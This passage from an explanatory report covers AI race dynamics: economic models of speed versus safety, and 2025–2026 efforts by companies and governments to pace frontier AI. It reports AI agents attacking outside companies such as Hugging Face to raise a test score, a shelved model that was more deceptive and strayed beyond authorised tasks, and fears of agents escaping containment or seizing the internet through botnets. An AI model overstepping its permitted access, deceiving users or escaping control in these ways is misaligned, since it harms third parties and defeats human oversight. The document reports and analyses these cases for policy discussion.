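The conclusion about harmful regulation depends on whose losses are counted. The model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff, and a disaster can at worst reduce a developer's winnings to nothing. In one variant it also hurts the other racers, which leaves both thresholds unchanged when the prize is close. The model includes no losses for people outside the race. If a disaster could kill them, a one-in-five risk would hardly justify leaving developers alone.

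The model also includes a chance that someone will catch an unsafe developer, who then loses the income from that step. This chance appears in neither threshold, because losing one step's income hardly matters when a huge prize is near. Han and colleagues infer that in a short race regulators have to control the speed of development itself. In a long race the regular income matters more, so monitoring becomes effective, and Han and colleagues think policy should in some cases even encourage more risk-taking.

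### More companies and a common rule

Two newer models include a catastrophe that hurts every competitor, whoever causes it. In one of them, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and being first to AGI is worth a great deal. Adding firms increases both total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

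In this model, some restraint is possible without a regulator. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down as well. The model also suggests that a badly chosen rule could backfire. In the model, limiting firms' access to computing power always delays AGI, but when there are few firms it can raise the risk, because they have less to devote to safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between one company's restraint and a rule for all. The paper considers three laboratories in one country whose AI can already automate machine-learning engineering but does not yet surpass human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Reaching that level early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but the danger created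 by its speed falls on all three.

Gan calculates how large a reduction in danger would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. A racing laboratory would require a reduction of *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, *κ* the advantage from a month's head start, and *π* the prize's share of the total value at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%. Under a shared rule that includes the danger to all three laboratories and ignores who wins, a reduction of *r* alone, or 0.25%, would be enough to justify the delay.

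In this model, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the chance is 47%. If only one laboratory slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals slow only partly and the chance falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement under the rule. These results are considerably less encouraging about voluntary restraint than the Chicago model's. If the prize were smaller, rivals might even respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

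These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan therefore assumes the speed of the race and works out how strong the competition must be to explain it. Under a much less alarming assumption, a common rule still reduces the chance of catastrophe, from 25% to 3.8%.

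In the model, the race could also end without a regulator if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some of their work private, and publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Safety requirements alone do less in the model. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%, because the laboratories would also race faster.

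### Rival governments

It remains unclear whether governments could agree on a common rule. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, much as Hinton had. Hinton hoped that a shared danger would bring the superpowers together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever won the race, it makes winning and losing worse by the same amount, so each side still prefers to win and both keep racing.

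In the RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more hopeful, finding that growing shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. The two results need not conflict. A shared danger gives both governments a reason to prefer a joint halt to a race if each can check that the other has stopped, though it does not give either a reason to come second.

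## The race and attempts to restrain it, 2025 to 2026

In May 2023 Hinton was worried about Google and Microsoft, but by November 2026 neither had the top-ranked AI model. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Google's newest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, whereas the company had once kept a working chatbot to itself for years.

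The best Chinese models are close behind the leading American ones. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. Raschka used benchmark scores, and the gap depends on what the benchmark measures. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer than three months.

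According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of as much as $740 billion is about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for the same four companies in 2025. Some of this money is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. The two original competitors, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, account for about half of the 2026 total and remain major builders of data centres.

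### Did Google and Microsoft start it?

Hinton expected the contest between Google and Microsoft to become a global race. There is now a global race, but their contest didn't necessarily cause it. Altman was warning American officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and four months before Microsoft showed the new Bing. Anthropic, whose model now ranks first, was also founded before either product.

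ChatGPT set off Google's "code red" two months before Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot. Bing made the threat to search much more concrete and probably led Google to release Bard earlier, but Google would very likely have entered the market before 2026 anyway.

The race also has a newer cause that has little to do with search. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, gives a company a reason to hurry even if no rival has just released anything, because a small research lead could grow.

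The Google–Microsoft contest therefore looks like one part of a larger rivalry. The contest ended the restraint of Google, which had been in the lead, and may have brought in money sooner, but the competition between the United States and China would have existed without it.

### Amodei's plan

A security incident in the summer of 2026 turned company leaders towards slowing down. A group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the attack the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

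Researchers at OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for governments to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction, which could be one country or many. The group thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although its longer plan puts international coordination first.

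The companies' first slowdowns were temporary, and each company set its own terms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps for companies and governments, which they need not take strictly in order.

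1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
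3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with attention to the problem of verification.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not slow anything down by itself but does make a slowdown easier to check. Six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This partly answers Hinton's doubt about verification, but it works only where a company gives evaluators access.

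Amodei thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that researchers want to understand. He believed an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

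Amodei wanted to gain that year without giving up the American lead, but if Raschka's estimate is even roughly right, the lead is much shorter than a year. Export controls might lengthen it. If they don't lengthen it enough, a year's delay would require China to slow down too, which makes the third step necessary, though it was the one he was least sure of. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asked the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which Chinese officials may well see as a request to accept second place.

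Anthropic also floated a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

### A six-week delay and a shelved model

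Anthropic's actions since then are weak evidence against Giansiracusa. In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, a measure that bears more directly on recursive self-improvement.

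The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of its length. The estimate depends heavily on the forecasters' model, but a small effect is to be expected when one company delays one training run, continues its other research and has rivals that don't stop. In Gan's model, too, a single careful laboratory achieved only part of the benefit of a common rule.

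Beyond the delay, Amodei wanted a law that would make companies assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also keep AI from improving itself without human limits and slow progress across the frontier. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Altman told CNBC the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

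OpenAI's decision to hold back a nearly finished product despite strong rivals is the best recent evidence against Hinton's remark that Google had "no choice" about releasing a chatbot. But OpenAI went without a new model only briefly, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A company can skip a model more easily when it expects to have a better one within weeks.

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

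An agreement of this kind needs a measure of model capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Using it could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, because that can add abilities without improving the score. The pause letter also lacked such a measure, but the companies are now at least debating one in public.

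### What governments have agreed

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign. The privacy association IAPP calls the same plan the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

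The accord is not legally binding. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. The text leaves open whether the steps could later become law. None of the steps the reporters describe would limit the speed of development.

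Tom Wheeler objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, came closer to Hinton's point when he told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the danger required legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but competition still gives the company a reason to write weak ones.

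Trump did not want to change those dynamics. On the day of the accord, he promised never to stifle the technology and said the race with China had a winner, a loser and no second place. Four days earlier, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control. Trump was less enthusiastic about cooperation, saying, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading."

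The channel still matters because it is one of the few measures that include both leading powers, and because an accident is less likely to be mistaken for an attack if a government can explain it quickly. But the channel doesn't commit either side to slow down.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published the same month in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements support Hinton's belief that Beijing has its own reasons to fear an AI takeover, but they are weak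 evidence that China would slow its companies, since a state can adopt safety standards and keep racing.

Britain wants a wider agreement, and on 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office explained in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now the proposal adds no binding law in Britain either.

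Companies have signed other international pledges. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms in President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, and that the French group CeSIA thought the call was too weak. In December, Google and Microsoft both signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the principles after a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

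The main measures of autumn 2026 compare as follows.

| Measure | Legal force | Who takes part | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Voluntary | One company | METR staff work inside the company |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six American companies | Auditors report to company boards |
| US–China incident channel | No limit on development | Two governments | No limit to check |
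| Manchester Compact | Proposal only | G20 countries, if they agree | Independent checks, still to be negotiated |

Some places have binding laws. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer powerful general-purpose models in its member states to assess and reduce serious risks. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop models, and it can't bind a laboratory that serves only the American or Chinese market. Global regulation would have to be binding, verifiable and common to all the leading countries, and no measure in force meets all three conditions.

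### Hinton's position since 2025

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton repeated his view that countries would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, even if they did not cooperate on other dangers. He now proposed an international network of institutes to study how to make AI benevolent. He thought the methods for this were largely separate from those that make AI more intelligent, so countries could share them without giving away their best models.

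The proposal depends on separating techniques that make a model more obedient from those that make it more useful. If a technique does both, a government has a commercial or military reason to keep it secret. The proposal also does not restrain the race itself.

In December 2025 Hinton told Business Insider that Google had been cautious early on because it feared for its reputation after Microsoft's embarrassment with Tay. In 2023 he had given two motives, reputation and concern about bad consequences. The later account makes Google's restraint look more like ordinary commercial prudence, and fits what LaMDA's product manager remembered. It also makes that restraint a less useful model for today, since a rival's popular product can quickly change what is prudent.

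By September 2026 Hinton was willing to support slowing the race as well as making it safer. He backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, as did the leaders of some other large AI companies (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In October he and Bengio joined about 400 researchers in calling for an international body to enforce AI safety standards (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). Bengio had signed the 2023 pause letter, but Hinton had refused to. The new request was aimed at containment failures, in which AI escapes the limits its developers set. The signatories also wanted companies to disclose AI breaches publicly (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

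That month Hinton also responded to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from what Hinton had told *The Guardian* about AI. In November he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, Forbes Australia reported.

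Hinton's support for a slowdown only partly departs from his position in May 2023, when he called a pause unrealistic because China wouldn't join and AI was too useful to give up. Amodei was asking for slower progress, which keeps most of the benefits, and he agreed with Hinton that a full stop was infeasible. The politics had also changed. In 2023 the top AI companies were hurrying to release chatbots, but in 2026 some of their leaders were asking for common limits. Bengio complained to the United Nations Security Council in September that the companies "say they are locked in a race", but companies that give this excuse have some reason to welcome a rule that also binds their rivals.

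Hinton's objection about verification still applies to any agreement with China. An international body for containment failures would have a somewhat easier job than one policing a pause, because an AI system that escapes and attacks other computers leaves victims who can report it, as Hugging Face could, while a secret training run may not. The body would still need governments to let it investigate, and it might never learn of a breach that stayed inside a military laboratory.
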